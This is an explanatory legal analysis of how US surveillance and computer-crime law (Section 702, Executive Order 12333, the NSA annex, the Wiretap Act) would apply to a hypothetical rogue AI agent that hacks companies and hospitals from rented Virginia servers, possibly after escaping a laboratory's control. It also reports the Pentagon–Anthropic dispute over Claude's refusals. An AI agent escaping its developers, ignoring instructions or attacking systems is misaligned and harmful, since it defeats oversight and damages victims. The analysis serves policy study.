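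The assurance has some value, but it comes from the department whose conduct is in question, and the public version of the staff report describes no independent check of which companies had received directives. The assurance is also narrower than the statute, and a future Attorney General could withdraw it without asking Congress or a judge. The temptation to do so would be strong in an AI emergency, because an agent moving between data centres might soon reach companies outside the promised category.

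A bill before Congress, H.R. 7901, would repeal the wider definition and have the FISA Court supervise demands for technical assistance. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition, as the Congressional Research Service noted.

### Using Section 702 against hackers

Intelligence agencies already use Section 702 to target hackers abroad. PCLOB staff described a case in which the FBI used Section 702 data to discover Chinese attempts to hack an American transport hub, then alerted the network's operators. In the second half of the 2025 financial year, 95% of the FBI's raw technical reporting on cyber threats relied on Section 702, as did 89% of its reporting on emerging and disruptive technologies. These figures come from the intelligence agencies and do not show how much the agencies could have learned by other means. But they suggest that the FBI would know much less about foreign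 hackers without the programme.

Suppose the NSA is already reading a foreign intelligence officer's email and learns that he has rented the servers in Virginia. An analyst could propose his account with the hosting company as a new selector. If the company had received a directive, it would have to hand over his communications. No judge would have to approve the new target, so this might take only hours. Paul Nakasone's complaint about slow warrants therefore applies mainly to hackers the NSA has not identified as foreigners abroad.

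The server's internet address might also be a selector, but only if all its known users were foreigners abroad. That would be a problem if the operator shared the machine with American customers. It is also uncertain how much of the agent's activity counts as the operator's communications. His instructions to the agent presumably count, but a list of passwords that the agent saved to a disk and never sent is less clearly a communication.

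Another advantage of Section 702 over an individual order is that the target does not have to be a foreign power or its agent, so the government may be able to reach a criminal gang abroad. Officials would still have to explain what foreign intelligence they expected to get and which certification covered it. This should be easy if the gang sells its services to a hostile government, but would be harder if it was only stealing money.

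If the operator is in California, the government cannot use Section 702, whatever the operator's nationality. If nobody is directing the agent, there is no foreigner abroad to target. Arguing that the agent is itself a legal "person" would not help the government, because that person would be in Virginia, and Section 702 forbids targeting anyone in the United States. The government might argue that copies running on servers overseas were separate foreign persons, but that would be a strange basis for surveillance, and no published ruling appears to have addressed it.

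Even lawful collection could bring in a lot of Americans' data. If the agent was sending the stolen hospital records to an operator abroad, the records would end up in a database that analysts could search, even though the patients had never contacted a foreigner.

### Searching for Americans

The agencies call a search of collected data a query. A "US person query" uses a term that is likely to identify a particular American, such as a name or telephone number. The American may be a company, and the term can even identify a piece of infrastructure. PCLOB staff gave these figures for the terms that agencies used or approved:

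| Year | FBI | NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | About 3,800 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

The FBI's query counts used to be far higher. It recorded more than three million queries in the first half of 2021, almost all from a few large batches that one user ran to find potential American victims of a Russian hacking campaign against critical infrastructure. If an AI agent broke into thousands of companies, the FBI could easily end up running searches on the same scale, for equally defensible reasons.

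Until 2021, the FBI's system searched Section 702 data by default, but users now have to choose to include it. They must also write down specific facts suggesting that a search will find foreign intelligence. A supervisor or lawyer must approve any US person query in advance, and a lawyer must approve every batch of queries. The FBI can skip advance approval for a US person query if the search could help with a threat to life or serious bodily harm. Searches about politicians, journalists and religious figures normally need more senior approval, but they also have an exception for cyber and infrastructure attacks.

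These rules followed serious abuses. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* cites an April 2022 FISA Court opinion that counted more than 278,000 improper searches. The FBI had searched for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the Capitol attack and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Compliance has since improved a lot. Justice Department auditors found that 98.66% of the FBI's US person queries in the year after April 2024 followed the rules.

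The FBI was not counting all its searches. Since 2014, one of its main systems had included a filter that let analysts pick a person from a list of people in contact with targets and see that person's messages. The Justice Department decided in February 2025 that each use of the filter was a separate query. Until then, analysts had used it without getting approval, writing a justification or leaving a record. The FBI turned the filter off, changed it to apply the normal rules for queries and turned it back on.

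PCLOB staff thought the risk to privacy had probably been minimal, because the filter almost always showed analysts part of what their first search had already found. Goitein was less reassured, testifying that agencies had made over 13,000 known searches in 2024 and that the true number might be much higher because the FBI had failed to track them all. The staff have a point about what analysts could already see, but the query rules exist because picking one American out of a large collection is itself an intrusion, and the filter made that very easy.

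The FISA Court ruled on the programme again on 17 March 2026. The ruling remains secret, but Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff have said it covers how analysts can read Americans' messages without a warrant (Macon, 2026, *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*).

### Should the FBI need a warrant?

Supporters of a warrant requirement argue that agencies should not be able to get an American's messages by collecting them from the person they were corresponding with. The FBI would need a judge's approval to read an American's email directly. In 2023, the majority on PCLOB recommended court approval before agencies reviewed Americans' communications, as Eric Tucker reported. Biden administration officials replied that this could delay urgent terrorism and spying investigations.

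Opponents also argue that the government has already collected the messages lawfully, so looking through them is not a new search. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law published an argument that the Fourth Amendment does not always require a warrant when the purpose is foreign intelligence. Three federal appeals courts have upheld incidental collection without a warrant.

The courts have been less supportive of the later searches. In 2019, one of those three appeals courts held that a query raises a separate Fourth Amendment question and sent the case back to the trial court. A federal judge in Brooklyn then ruled that the FBI had violated the Constitution by searching for a US resident's messages without a warrant, though she allowed prosecutors to use the evidence, as Locke Step recounted. Her ruling was a single trial court's decision, so it did not settle the law nationwide.

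The best argument against requiring a warrant in an AI emergency would be that the FBI may need to search for victims. It might search Section 702 data for the names of companies in Virginia to find out whether the agent had attacked them. It could not show probable cause that the companies had done anything wrong. They would probably consent, but the FBI might not know whom to ask until it had searched.

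Congress could solve most of this problem by writing exceptions into a warrant requirement. The proposal that the House rejected on a 212–212 tie in April 2024 had exceptions for emergencies, for people who consented and for searches using the technical signatures of malicious software. Under it, the FBI could probably have searched for the agent's code and for victims who agreed. Unless there was an immediate threat to life, it would have needed a warrant to read the private messages of an American it suspected of running the agent, which seems reasonable.

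The existing rules may also discourage legitimate searches. Justice Department officials told PCLOB staff that FBI employees might be avoiding queries because of the paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment for simple mistakes. The evidence is anecdotal, and neither the department nor the FBI has studied the question systematically. But some employees were reportedly reading through Section 702 data by hand to avoid running a query.

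### When an AI model does the searching

That workaround would be much easier for an AI model. The agencies define a query as using one or more terms to retrieve collected information. This definition works well enough when an analyst types in a name, but it is harder to apply when the analyst asks a model which American companies the agent has attacked and who at each company has been in touch with the operator.

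The model might run hundreds of searches to answer, many of them for particular Americans. Judging by the Justice Department's decision about the filter, each search would probably count as a separate query. At the FBI, a supervisor or lawyer would have to approve the name of each American it searched for in advance, based on specific facts, so the model would spend most of the emergency waiting for approval.

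Alternatively, the agency could have the model read everything in the collection and report anything suspicious. Nobody would have typed an American's name, so there might be no US person query to approve or count, even if the answer consisted entirely of Americans' names. The rules on sharing Americans' information would still apply to the model's findings, but the rules on searching, which Congress has spent years strengthening, might hardly apply. A model could also remove some of the protection that has always come from people being able to read only so many messages in a day.

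More than two dozen advocacy groups raised a similar concern in a letter to congressional leaders in November 2026. According to *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* in Common Dreams, they warned that AI tools were making it cheaper and easier for the government to analyse Americans' data and reveal their habits, associations and beliefs. The groups asked for a warrant requirement, but if it relied on the current definition of a query, it might miss the searches that worried them. Congress would do better to require approval whenever a system singles out an American's communications, however it finds them.

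AI could also make oversight easier, since software can record every message a model opens and every step it takes, but the agencies would have to build systems to do that. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce near-real-time monitoring of its Section 702 searches within a year.

### The lapse and the fight over renewal

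Congress came fairly close to renewing Section 702. In April 2026 the House voted 235 to 191 to extend it to April 2029, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. That month, President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the President's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Even Democrats who usually supported the programme refused to renew it while Pulte was the President's choice, as WBAA reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*.

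Pulte held the job only briefly, and some of those Democrats now want to renew the law before their party takes control of Congress in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects the next Congress to pass a "very different" version (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Wyden opposes renewal this year without major reforms. He told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

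Supporters of Section 702 hope to attach its renewal to the annual defence bill. The Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the CIA have written to Congress asking it to restore the law. Whether the defence bill would include the renewal was still unsettled on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Negotiators were still working on the bill in early December.

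The lapse has so far made little practical difference. Jay Clayton, who replaced Pulte, testified in November that it had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He was more worried that companies might stop cooperating. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) gives good reasons to doubt that they will. Companies face fines of at least $250,000 a day for defying a valid directive and remain immune from lawsuits if they comply. Yahoo refused to obey a directive during a similar lapse in 2008, and the FISA Court ordered it to comply.

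### An emergency during the lapse

The law clearly preserves directives that officials issued before the lapse, but the agent in Virginia might be on the servers of a company that has never received one. It is less clear whether officials can now send that company a directive. The government could argue that the court's approval of the programme remains in force and includes the power to enlist whichever providers it needs. The company could reply that Congress preserved existing directives but let the power to issue new ones expire.

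The government would have a reasonable chance of winning, but perhaps not quickly. WBAA quoted Goitein as saying the FISA Court has 30 days to resolve a company's challenge. She expected it to act faster because it had ruled on the lapse question before. But that case involved a directive Yahoo had already received, so it would not settle the argument about new directives.

Section 702 also had an emergency clause. If important intelligence might be lost while the court was considering a certification, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence could authorise collection immediately and submit the certification to the court within seven days. This clause could have been useful in an AI emergency that did not fit any of the existing categories, but it probably cannot be used now. The transition rules, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, keep existing orders,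 authorisations and directives in effect until they expire, and an emergency authorisation issued after 12 June would be new.

The same problem applies to a new certification for AI threats. Officials might try to amend one of the four existing certifications instead, because the old statute let them do so at any time. No court appears to have published a ruling on whether that power survived the lapse.

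A new certification might not have arrived in time anyway. Congress authorised the use of Section 702 against drug trafficking in April 2024, and the government asked the FISA Court to approve a certification that December. In February 2025 the judge approved the certification but rejected some of the NSA's and CIA's rules because they did not adequately protect Americans' information. The court approved revised rules in April, and collection was ready to begin in mid-2025. The judge's caution improved the rules, but an AI agent could do a lot of damage in far less time.

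For now, the government's safest course in Virginia would be to use an existing certification and a company that already has a directive. This could work well if the operator were a known foreign intelligence officer using a large cloud provider. Once the March 2026 approval expires, unless Congress has acted, the government would need an individual FISA order even for that operator and would lose its chance of using FISA against an ordinary criminal gang abroad.

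According to the Congressional Research Service, senior Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio in June to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order authorising surveillance, if necessary, to replace what was lost in the lapse. An executive order cannot repeal FISA's exclusivity rule, so it would be a weak basis for tapping a data centre in Virginia. The President has much more freedom to order collection overseas, where the operator's own computers might be.

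## Executive Order 12333 and the rules for military intelligence

A president who wanted more surveillance without waiting for Congress would probably start with Executive Order 12333, which sets the general rules for American intelligence agencies. The NSA does much of its work abroad under this order, without a judge's approval. The order does not let the NSA tap a data centre in Virginia, because FISA governs that. But Americans' messages often travel through other countries or sit on computers there, and agencies can buy data about Americans in the United States. The government could learn a lot about the AI agent from both sources, and the executive branch sets most of the rules for them.

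### What the order allows

President Reagan issued *Executive Order 12333* in December 1981, and later presidents have amended it. The order makes the NSA responsible for signals intelligence, which is information from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Other agencies may collect it only if the Secretary of Defense delegates the work to them. Inside the United States, the FBI coordinates counterintelligence and the secret collection of foreign intelligence from human sources.

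Executive Order 12333 defines "foreign intelligence" more broadly than FISA does, to include information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of any foreign government, organisation or person. The NSA could therefore investigate a foreign criminal gang abroad even if a FISA judge would not accept the gang as a foreign power. Information about an AI agent that nobody directs would not fit this definition, but information about foreigners whom officials suspected of directing one would.

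Agencies may collect, keep or share information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The order lists ten kinds of information that these procedures must allow, including public information, foreign intelligence, information needed to protect the safety of people or organisations, and signs of crime that an agency finds by accident. These categories would cover most of what investigators wanted to know about the agent's victims, but the agency would still need a lawful way to get the information.

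The order also restricts methods. Agencies must use the least intrusive techniques feasible inside the United States or against US persons abroad, so in Virginia they should normally ask the hosting company for records before tapping its cables. The FBI does most of the collection inside the country. Other agencies may also collect there to obtain significant foreign intelligence, but not to learn about Americans' domestic activities. If a technique would require a warrant in a criminal case, the Attorney General must follow FISA and find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Officials who don't know who owns the AI agent would again be unable to support that finding.

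Nobody can sue to enforce the order, because it creates no legal rights. Agency heads must report suspected violations to the Intelligence Oversight Board, which advises the President.

### When information counts as collected

The detailed rules for the military are in Manual 5240.01, which the Defense Department reissued in August 2016. The NSA is part of that department and must follow the manual. Under NSA (2022) policy, interception that affects privacy protected by the Fourth Amendment must also comply with either FISA or a special annex on signals intelligence.

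The 2016 manual changed the meaning of "collection". Lawfare explained that under the previous version, information counted as collected only once an agency officially accepted it for use. An agency could therefore hold a large amount of data about Americans before some of the protections applied. Information now counts as collected when the agency receives it. According to an official account published by PACOM, the US military's Pacific command, the change was meant to make the deadlines for deleting Americans' information apply consistently. The new definition would also help if an AI model read the data, because the protections start before any analyst looks at it.

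The annex is more recent and replaced rules the NSA had last significantly updated in 1988 (Kris, 2021, *The NSA's New SIGINT Annex*). David Kris, a former Justice Department official who has advised the NSA, saw no sign that politics had influenced it, although the agency released it between the 2020 election and the change of president.

The annex, formally the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual S-5240.01-A* (2021), lets the NSA keep unevaluated material for up to five years. For encrypted messages, the five years start only when the NSA makes them readable, so it could hold some of the agent's traffic for much longer. The NSA's director can add up to 20 years by certifying to the congressional intelligence committees that national security requires it. The NSA can permanently keep communications it judges to be foreign intelligence, including ones about Americans.

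As under FISA, NSA reports normally leave out Americans' identities unless the recipient needs them both to understand the intelligence and to do official work. The annex mentions victims of foreign cyber threats and cybercrime, so the NSA could probably tell the FBI which Virginia companies the agent had attacked.

### How domestic messages end up abroad

An email between two people in Richmond might leave the country on its way. Network operators choose routes partly for cost and spare capacity, so messages don't always take the shortest one. Cloud companies may also keep copies of customers' files in several countries. Senders usually don't know where their emails have traveled.

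FISA often does not apply once a message is abroad, because its rules on wiretaps and other devices cover only surveillance inside the United States. It still applies if the NSA intentionally targets a particular, known American who is in the United States, and it generally requires a court order to target an American overseas. But if the NSA is targeting foreigners, or nobody in particular, a tap in another country may fall outside FISA even if it picks up messages between Americans.

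In October 2013, the Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart had secretly tapped private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres outside the United States. The report was based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The NSA denied that it was using Executive Order 12333 to get around FISA. Whatever its intentions, the episode showed that customers could lose FISA's protection when a company moved their data to another country.

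The annex provides a partial replacement. It forbids the NSA from intentionally collecting wholly domestic communications unless FISA or one of a few specific exceptions allows it. The agency must also make every reasonable effort to reduce accidental collection. But unlike Section 702, the annex allows bulk collection, meaning collection without search terms or other filters, when it is necessary for technical or operational reasons. A bulk tap on a foreign cable might pick up a lot of domestic traffic without any official intending to.

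The NSA must destroy wholly domestic messages that it collects by accident, much as it must under FISA. This protection depends on the NSA noticing that both ends of the conversation are in the United States, which would be difficult if the agent disguised its location.

The annex also requires analysts who are unsure of someone's status to presume that a person or organisation in the United States is a US person, and that anyone not known to be in the country is a foreigner. They must take reasonable steps to check before targeting anyone. In the example, the company renting the Virginia servers would initially have a US person's protection, while an operator hiding behind a chain of foreign machines would not.

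A front company might lose that protection more easily than under FISA. The order's definition of a US person excludes any corporation that a foreign government directs and controls, even if the government conceals the connection. But analysts would need specific information about the connection, and surveillance of the company in Virginia would still have to comply with FISA.

The order would be most useful if the operator were abroad. Once the NSA had identified his computer, it could try to intercept his instructions before they reached Virginia, without a court order or an American company's help. This might be the fastest way to find out what the agent was supposed to do. But if the agent were sending stolen files from Virginia to Ohio by way of Toronto, the NSA could not deliberately collect that traffic in Toronto just because it had left the country.

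### Searching for Americans in the NSA's data

The NSA may already have useful information about the people behind the agent. The annex restricts searches of communications for US persons or anyone in the United States, but allows such searches on several grounds.

| Ground for the search | Who approves | Maximum period |
|---|---|---|
| The person or company consents | No special approval | Depends on the consent |
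| A life, someone's physical safety, or the physical security of a defence installation or government property is in imminent danger | NSA director or a delegate | 72 hours, unless another ground applies |
| There is probable cause that the person is an agent, officer or employee of a foreign power | Attorney General | 90 days |
| The person is reasonably believed to be planning, or involved in planning, a "significant cyber incident" | Attorney General | 90 days |
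| The person is reasonably believed to have taken part in such an incident, and it is important to learn whether a foreign power may be involved | Attorney General | 90 days |
| The person is reasonably believed to have a foreign connection, and the search could protect critical infrastructure from significant harm | Attorney General | 90 days |

The fifth ground fits the Virginia example well. FISA requires evidence of a foreign power before the government can start watching the servers. The annex lets the Attorney General approve a search of existing data to find out whether a foreign power is involved. If the NSA had already intercepted a foreign intelligence officer discussing the servers, the search could produce the facts the FBI needed for a FISA application.

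The provision for significant cyber incidents would not cover every AI incident, because the incident must be likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, or the public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. An agent that had broken into hundreds of companies would probably qualify, but one that had stolen a few passwords might not. The NSA director's emergency power is faster but narrower, since a private data centre is not government property. Another provision allows searches about foreign cyber threats under internal NSA policy, but the government has blacked out part of it in the public version.

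The rules for metadata are far looser. For a documented foreign intelligence purpose, the NSA can analyse it regardless of anyone's nationality or location. One method is contact chaining, in which a computer starts with one address, finds every address it has contacted, and then finds the contacts of those addresses. The definition of metadata expressly includes communications between machines, so analysts could start with a server in Virginia and map much of the agent's spread, including through American companies, as far as the NSA's existing data allowed. A reasonable suspicion that a foreigner was running the agent might be enough to justify this, though curiosity about the agent would not be.

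AI models open a gap in the annex similar to the one in the Section 702 query rules. The annex treats decrypting, sorting and labelling messages as "processing", and its search rules apply to processing that retrieves the contents "for human inspection". A government lawyer could argue that those rules do not cover a model that reads millions of messages and gives analysts only its conclusions.

### Helping the FBI and fighting abroad

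The order lets intelligence agencies lend equipment, technical knowledge and experts to other federal agencies. The lending agency's general counsel must approve each use of expert staff. Agencies may also help local police in this way when lives are in danger, and may give other help that the law does not prohibit.

In Virginia, NSA specialists could help the FBI analyse the agent's code and recognise a foreign intelligence service's methods. They could work on data the FBI had obtained with a warrant, but their involvement would not entitle the FBI to collect more data or the NSA to monitor the rest of the data centre.

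The same officer, currently General Rudd, has led both the NSA and Cyber Command since 2010, but the two organisations have separate legal powers. The NSA gathers intelligence under Executive Order 12333 and the surveillance laws. Cyber Command carries out military operations, which can include disabling an enemy's computers. Congress has authorised such operations in foreign networks, and the Posse Comitatus Act generally bars the armed forces from enforcing the law at home.

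If the operator were controlling the agent from a server in another country, the NSA could watch that server, and Cyber Command could disable it with approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense. Neither could simply break into the Virginia machines and delete the agent. Military personnel can also collect signals intelligence under the NSA director's authority, but then the annex applies to them. The rules therefore depend on the mission, even when the same people have the skills to do either job.

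Having one person lead both the NSA and Cyber Command makes it easier to move from spying to disruption. It also leaves that one person to weigh the value of watching a foreign server against the harm of leaving it running. Congress has barred the Defense Department from separating the two jobs until senior leaders certify that this would not make Cyber Command less effective.

### Buying data instead of collecting it

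An agency might not need to intercept domestic traffic if it can buy records of that traffic from a company. Executive Order 12333 allows agencies to collect publicly available information about Americans, and Manual 5240.01 defines that to include information the public can buy. Data brokers sell location histories from phone apps, browsing records and much other data that investigators would otherwise need a court order to get.

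The NSA has bought domestic internet data. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden released a letter in which Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, confirmed that it was buying "netflow" records. Such records show which computers have exchanged data, when and how much, but not the content. Some of the records covered communications entirely within the United States. Nakasone said they helped protect American military networks from foreign hackers. He also said the NSA did not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States.

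Netflow records are almost exactly what investigators would want on the first day in Virginia. If the NSA already subscribed to a suitable feed, analysts might see within hours which machines the servers had contacted, though the records would probably be incomplete. Analysts would not need a warrant or proof that a foreign power was involved, but they would still need an authorised intelligence purpose.

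Agencies argue that buying data is not a search, because they are not forcing anyone to hand it over. Critics reply that the government should not be able to buy what it would need a warrant to demand. The Supreme Court's *Carpenter* decision on phone location records gives the critics a good argument, but the Court has not ruled on purchased data. A federal privacy law restricts telephone and internet companies from giving customer records directly to the government, but generally does not stop them from selling the records to a broker who resells them. In April 2024, the House voted 219 to 199 to close this loophole, but the Senate did not vote on the bill.

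Buying records used to be much easier than analyzing them. An AI model can combine location, browsing and purchase records on millions of people far more cheaply than analysts could, so surveillance that was lawful but impractical may now be practical. This is one reason a contract allowing "any lawful use" of a model could matter so much.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It would not let the government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon insisted on being free to use technology it had acquired for any lawful purpose, without private suppliers deciding which operations were acceptable.

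Both sides had a serious argument. Military officials answer to elected leaders and the courts, while nobody elected Anthropic to choose between lawful missions. Commanders also need to know whether a system will work in an emergency. But the surveillance laws have large gaps, and a company may reasonably refuse to supply a tool for exploiting them. For example, using a model to profile millions of Americans from purchased data might well be lawful, but many people would call it mass surveillance.

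On 27 February 2026, after the talks broke down, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government used two statutes, which led to separate lawsuits in California and Washington.

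In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the measures before her were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The government had argued that Anthropic might keep secret access to its models after delivering them, and that its increasingly hostile statements to the press made it untrustworthy. Lin found that the company had no such access to models in national security systems. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that she also noted Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to provide its technology days before calling the company a risk. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

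The Washington case went the other way. On 25 September, the federal appeals court there upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon had reason to worry that a critical defence system might not work when needed. He cited tasks the model had refused and a disagreement over its use in an overseas operation. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building safety restrictions into its products (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

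The courts were applying different statutes, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet, and the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its systems and contract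 work in the meantime.

Even if Anthropic wins, its terms will bind only the customers who accept them. In an AI emergency, the Pentagon could use another company's model to analyse data about Americans if that company agreed and the law allowed it.

### What a president could change alone

Congress did not enact Executive Order 12333, so a president can amend or replace it without a congressional vote. President George W. Bush rewrote much of it in July 2008 through *Executive Order 13470* (White House, 2008). A president might also change it without announcing the change. In December 2007, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it, and does not have to issue a new one.

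The procedures are even easier to change. The Secretary of Defense can revise the military's rules with the Attorney General's approval, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence, and all three officials work for the President. The order requires them to make new procedures available to the congressional intelligence committees but does not give the committees a veto.

On the first day of an AI emergency, the President could therefore remove the duty to use the least intrusive methods, let the NSA search its overseas data for any American the agent had contacted, or make it easier to share Americans' names. These changes might be reasonable for finding victims, but they would not expire when the emergency ended unless the President set a time limit.

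A new executive order could not override limits set by Congress or the Constitution. FISA generally requires a court order to target an American abroad. In 2014, Congress also wrote into law the basic five-year limit on keeping unevaluated communications, with exceptions. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans overseas too, although a federal appeals court in New York held in 2008 that searches of citizens abroad must be reasonable but do not require a warrant.

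The law is least clear about domestic messages that the NSA could collect abroad. The annex forbids deliberately collecting most of them, but the executive branch could withdraw that ban. FISA's definitions might not cover a foreign tap that targeted no particular American. But the exclusivity rule also applies to intercepting domestic communications, so a judge might hold that it protects those messages wherever they travel. The government could reply that Congress did not intend its domestic wiretap laws to apply abroad. No published ruling appears to settle the question, and one would be hard to get because people would rarely know that the NSA had secretly copied their messages, and so would rarely sue.

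## What companies may monitor and share

The hosting company in Virginia, the companies the agent has broken into, and the network operators that carry its traffic can see much that the NSA cannot, and the law lets them share some of it with the government. The rules come mostly from criminal law and cybersecurity law, which apply whether or not a foreign power is involved. Several of the legal routes for sharing don't require a judge's approval, but the fastest ones depend on a company being willing to help.

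### What a company may do on its own network

The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting other people's communications, with some exceptions. Under the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), a company whose equipment carries a communication may intercept, use or disclose it when necessary to provide the service or to protect the company's own "rights or property". A telephone company may not listen to its customers at random, except for quality checks. But that restriction covers only communications containing a human voice, so it would not protect an AI agent's data traffic.

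If the agent is attacking the hosting company's other customers, the company can clearly investigate. Its position is weaker if the renter pays on time and the agent attacks only people who aren't customers, although the company could argue that other networks will start blocking its addresses. Courts have generally expected a real connection between the monitoring and a threat to the provider. If the FBI tells the company what to look for, a court may treat the company as acting for the government and apply the Fourth Amendment. The company is safest if it investigates for its own reasons and reports what it finds.

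The rule for metadata is looser. A provider may record that a communication took place if it does so to protect itself, its users or another provider handling the same message from fraud or abuse. This would probably cover a list of the machines the agent had contacted.

The developer of the AI model might know even more. If the agent uses a commercial model over the internet, the developer has both the instructions and the answers in readable form. The developer is arguably a party to those exchanges and could let the FBI watch them, though no published ruling appears to settle the point. The developer would not have this access if the operator were running a downloaded open-weight model, one whose internal settings anyone can copy, on the rented servers.

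### Consent and computer trespassers

Officials may intercept a communication if one of the parties agrees. When the AI agent sends commands to a law firm's server, the firm is a party to the communication and can let the FBI monitor it. The renter may also have agreed to monitoring in the hosting contract, but a clause that lets the hosting company monitor does not necessarily cover the FBI.

Consent works less well when the agent passes traffic through one victim to reach the next, which is a common way for hackers to hide. The law firm is not obviously a party to a message that only crosses its server. Congress dealt with this in October 2001, partly because the owners of hacked computers often lacked the skill or equipment to track intruders themselves. The U.S. Code now lets officials intercept a "computer trespasser's" communications to, through or from a computer on four conditions:

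- the computer's owner or operator authorises it;
- the official is lawfully engaged in an investigation;
- there are reasonable grounds to believe that the contents will be relevant to the investigation;
- the interception does not acquire anyone else's communications.

The computer trespasser exception requires no judge's approval, has no time limit, and does not require officials to know who the trespasser is. FISA's wiretap definition has a matching exception. On paper, this is the best tool available for the first day of an AI emergency, as long as victims know their systems have been breached. But the exception covers only the trespasser's communications. That limit would be hard to meet on a busy server, because the FBI would have to separate the agent's traffic from everyone else's before copying any of it.

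### Is an AI agent a trespasser?

A trespasser is "a person who accesses a protected computer without authorization", and almost any computer on the internet counts as protected. The U.S. Code defines "person" for this purpose as a government employee or agent, or any individual, partnership, association, joint stock company, trust or corporation. This list omits the vague word "entity", which FISA's definition includes, so the government would need to find a person behind the AI agent.

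If somebody is directing the agent, that person is clearly the trespasser and the agent is a tool, like any other malicious program. If a laboratory has lost control of an experimental agent, the government could argue that the laboratory is accessing the victims' computers through its software, since the definition of a trespasser does not require intent. The laboratory could reply that it accessed nothing and that the agent ignored its instructions. No published ruling appears to have decided the question.

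A judge would probably be reluctant to accept the laboratory's reply. The Wiretap Act protects transfers of data whether a person or a program sends them, so without the exception, a runaway program's traffic would have more protection than a human intruder's. But the statute uses the word "person", and officials who wrongly rely on the exception could face prosecution or a lawsuit. A cautious FBI lawyer would rely on the victims' consent where possible and get a court order for the rest.

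The renter in Virginia is probably not a trespasser on the rented servers themselves. The definition excludes anyone the owner knows to have a contract for access to the computer, and he has one, even if he is breaking its terms. The hosting company could end the contract, and further access might well be trespassing, but ending it could warn the operator that someone had noticed him.

### Disclosure when lives are in danger

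A company that offers communication or storage services to the public generally may not voluntarily give its customers' messages to the government. In an emergency, however, it may disclose them if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay, according to the text on FindLaw. The U.S. Code (2010) applies the same test to customer records. It also requires the Attorney General to report to Congress each year the number of accounts from which the Justice Department has received emergency disclosures.

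An agent that had disabled a hospital's computers would probably meet the test, while one that was only stealing industrial designs would not. The hosting company might have to rely on the FBI's account of the danger. The exception mainly concerns stored messages, and it does not authorise the FBI to tap live traffic. A company can share with any government agency, so it could in principle go directly to the NSA, but it is free to refuse either the NSA or the FBI.

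These restrictions do not apply to companies that run servers only for their own use. If the agent had escaped from a laboratory's own machines, the laboratory could give its logs to the FBI the same day, even if there were no emergency.

### Subpoenas, warrants and wiretaps

When a company will not volunteer data, the FBI can compel it to hand over a good deal. In the example, the main options are these:

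| What the FBI wants | What it needs |
|---|---|
| To stop the hosting company deleting data | A request to preserve it for 90 days, which the FBI can renew once |
| The renter's name, payment details and connection times | A subpoena |
| A live record of which machines the servers contact | A court order, based on a statement that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation |
| Files stored on the servers | A warrant based on probable cause |
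| The contents of live traffic | A wiretap order |

The preservation request partly addresses Paul Nakasone's complaint about slow warrants, because the company must keep what it already has while the FBI goes to court. But the company does not have to record anything new, so anything the agent stores only in a machine's memory could still be lost.

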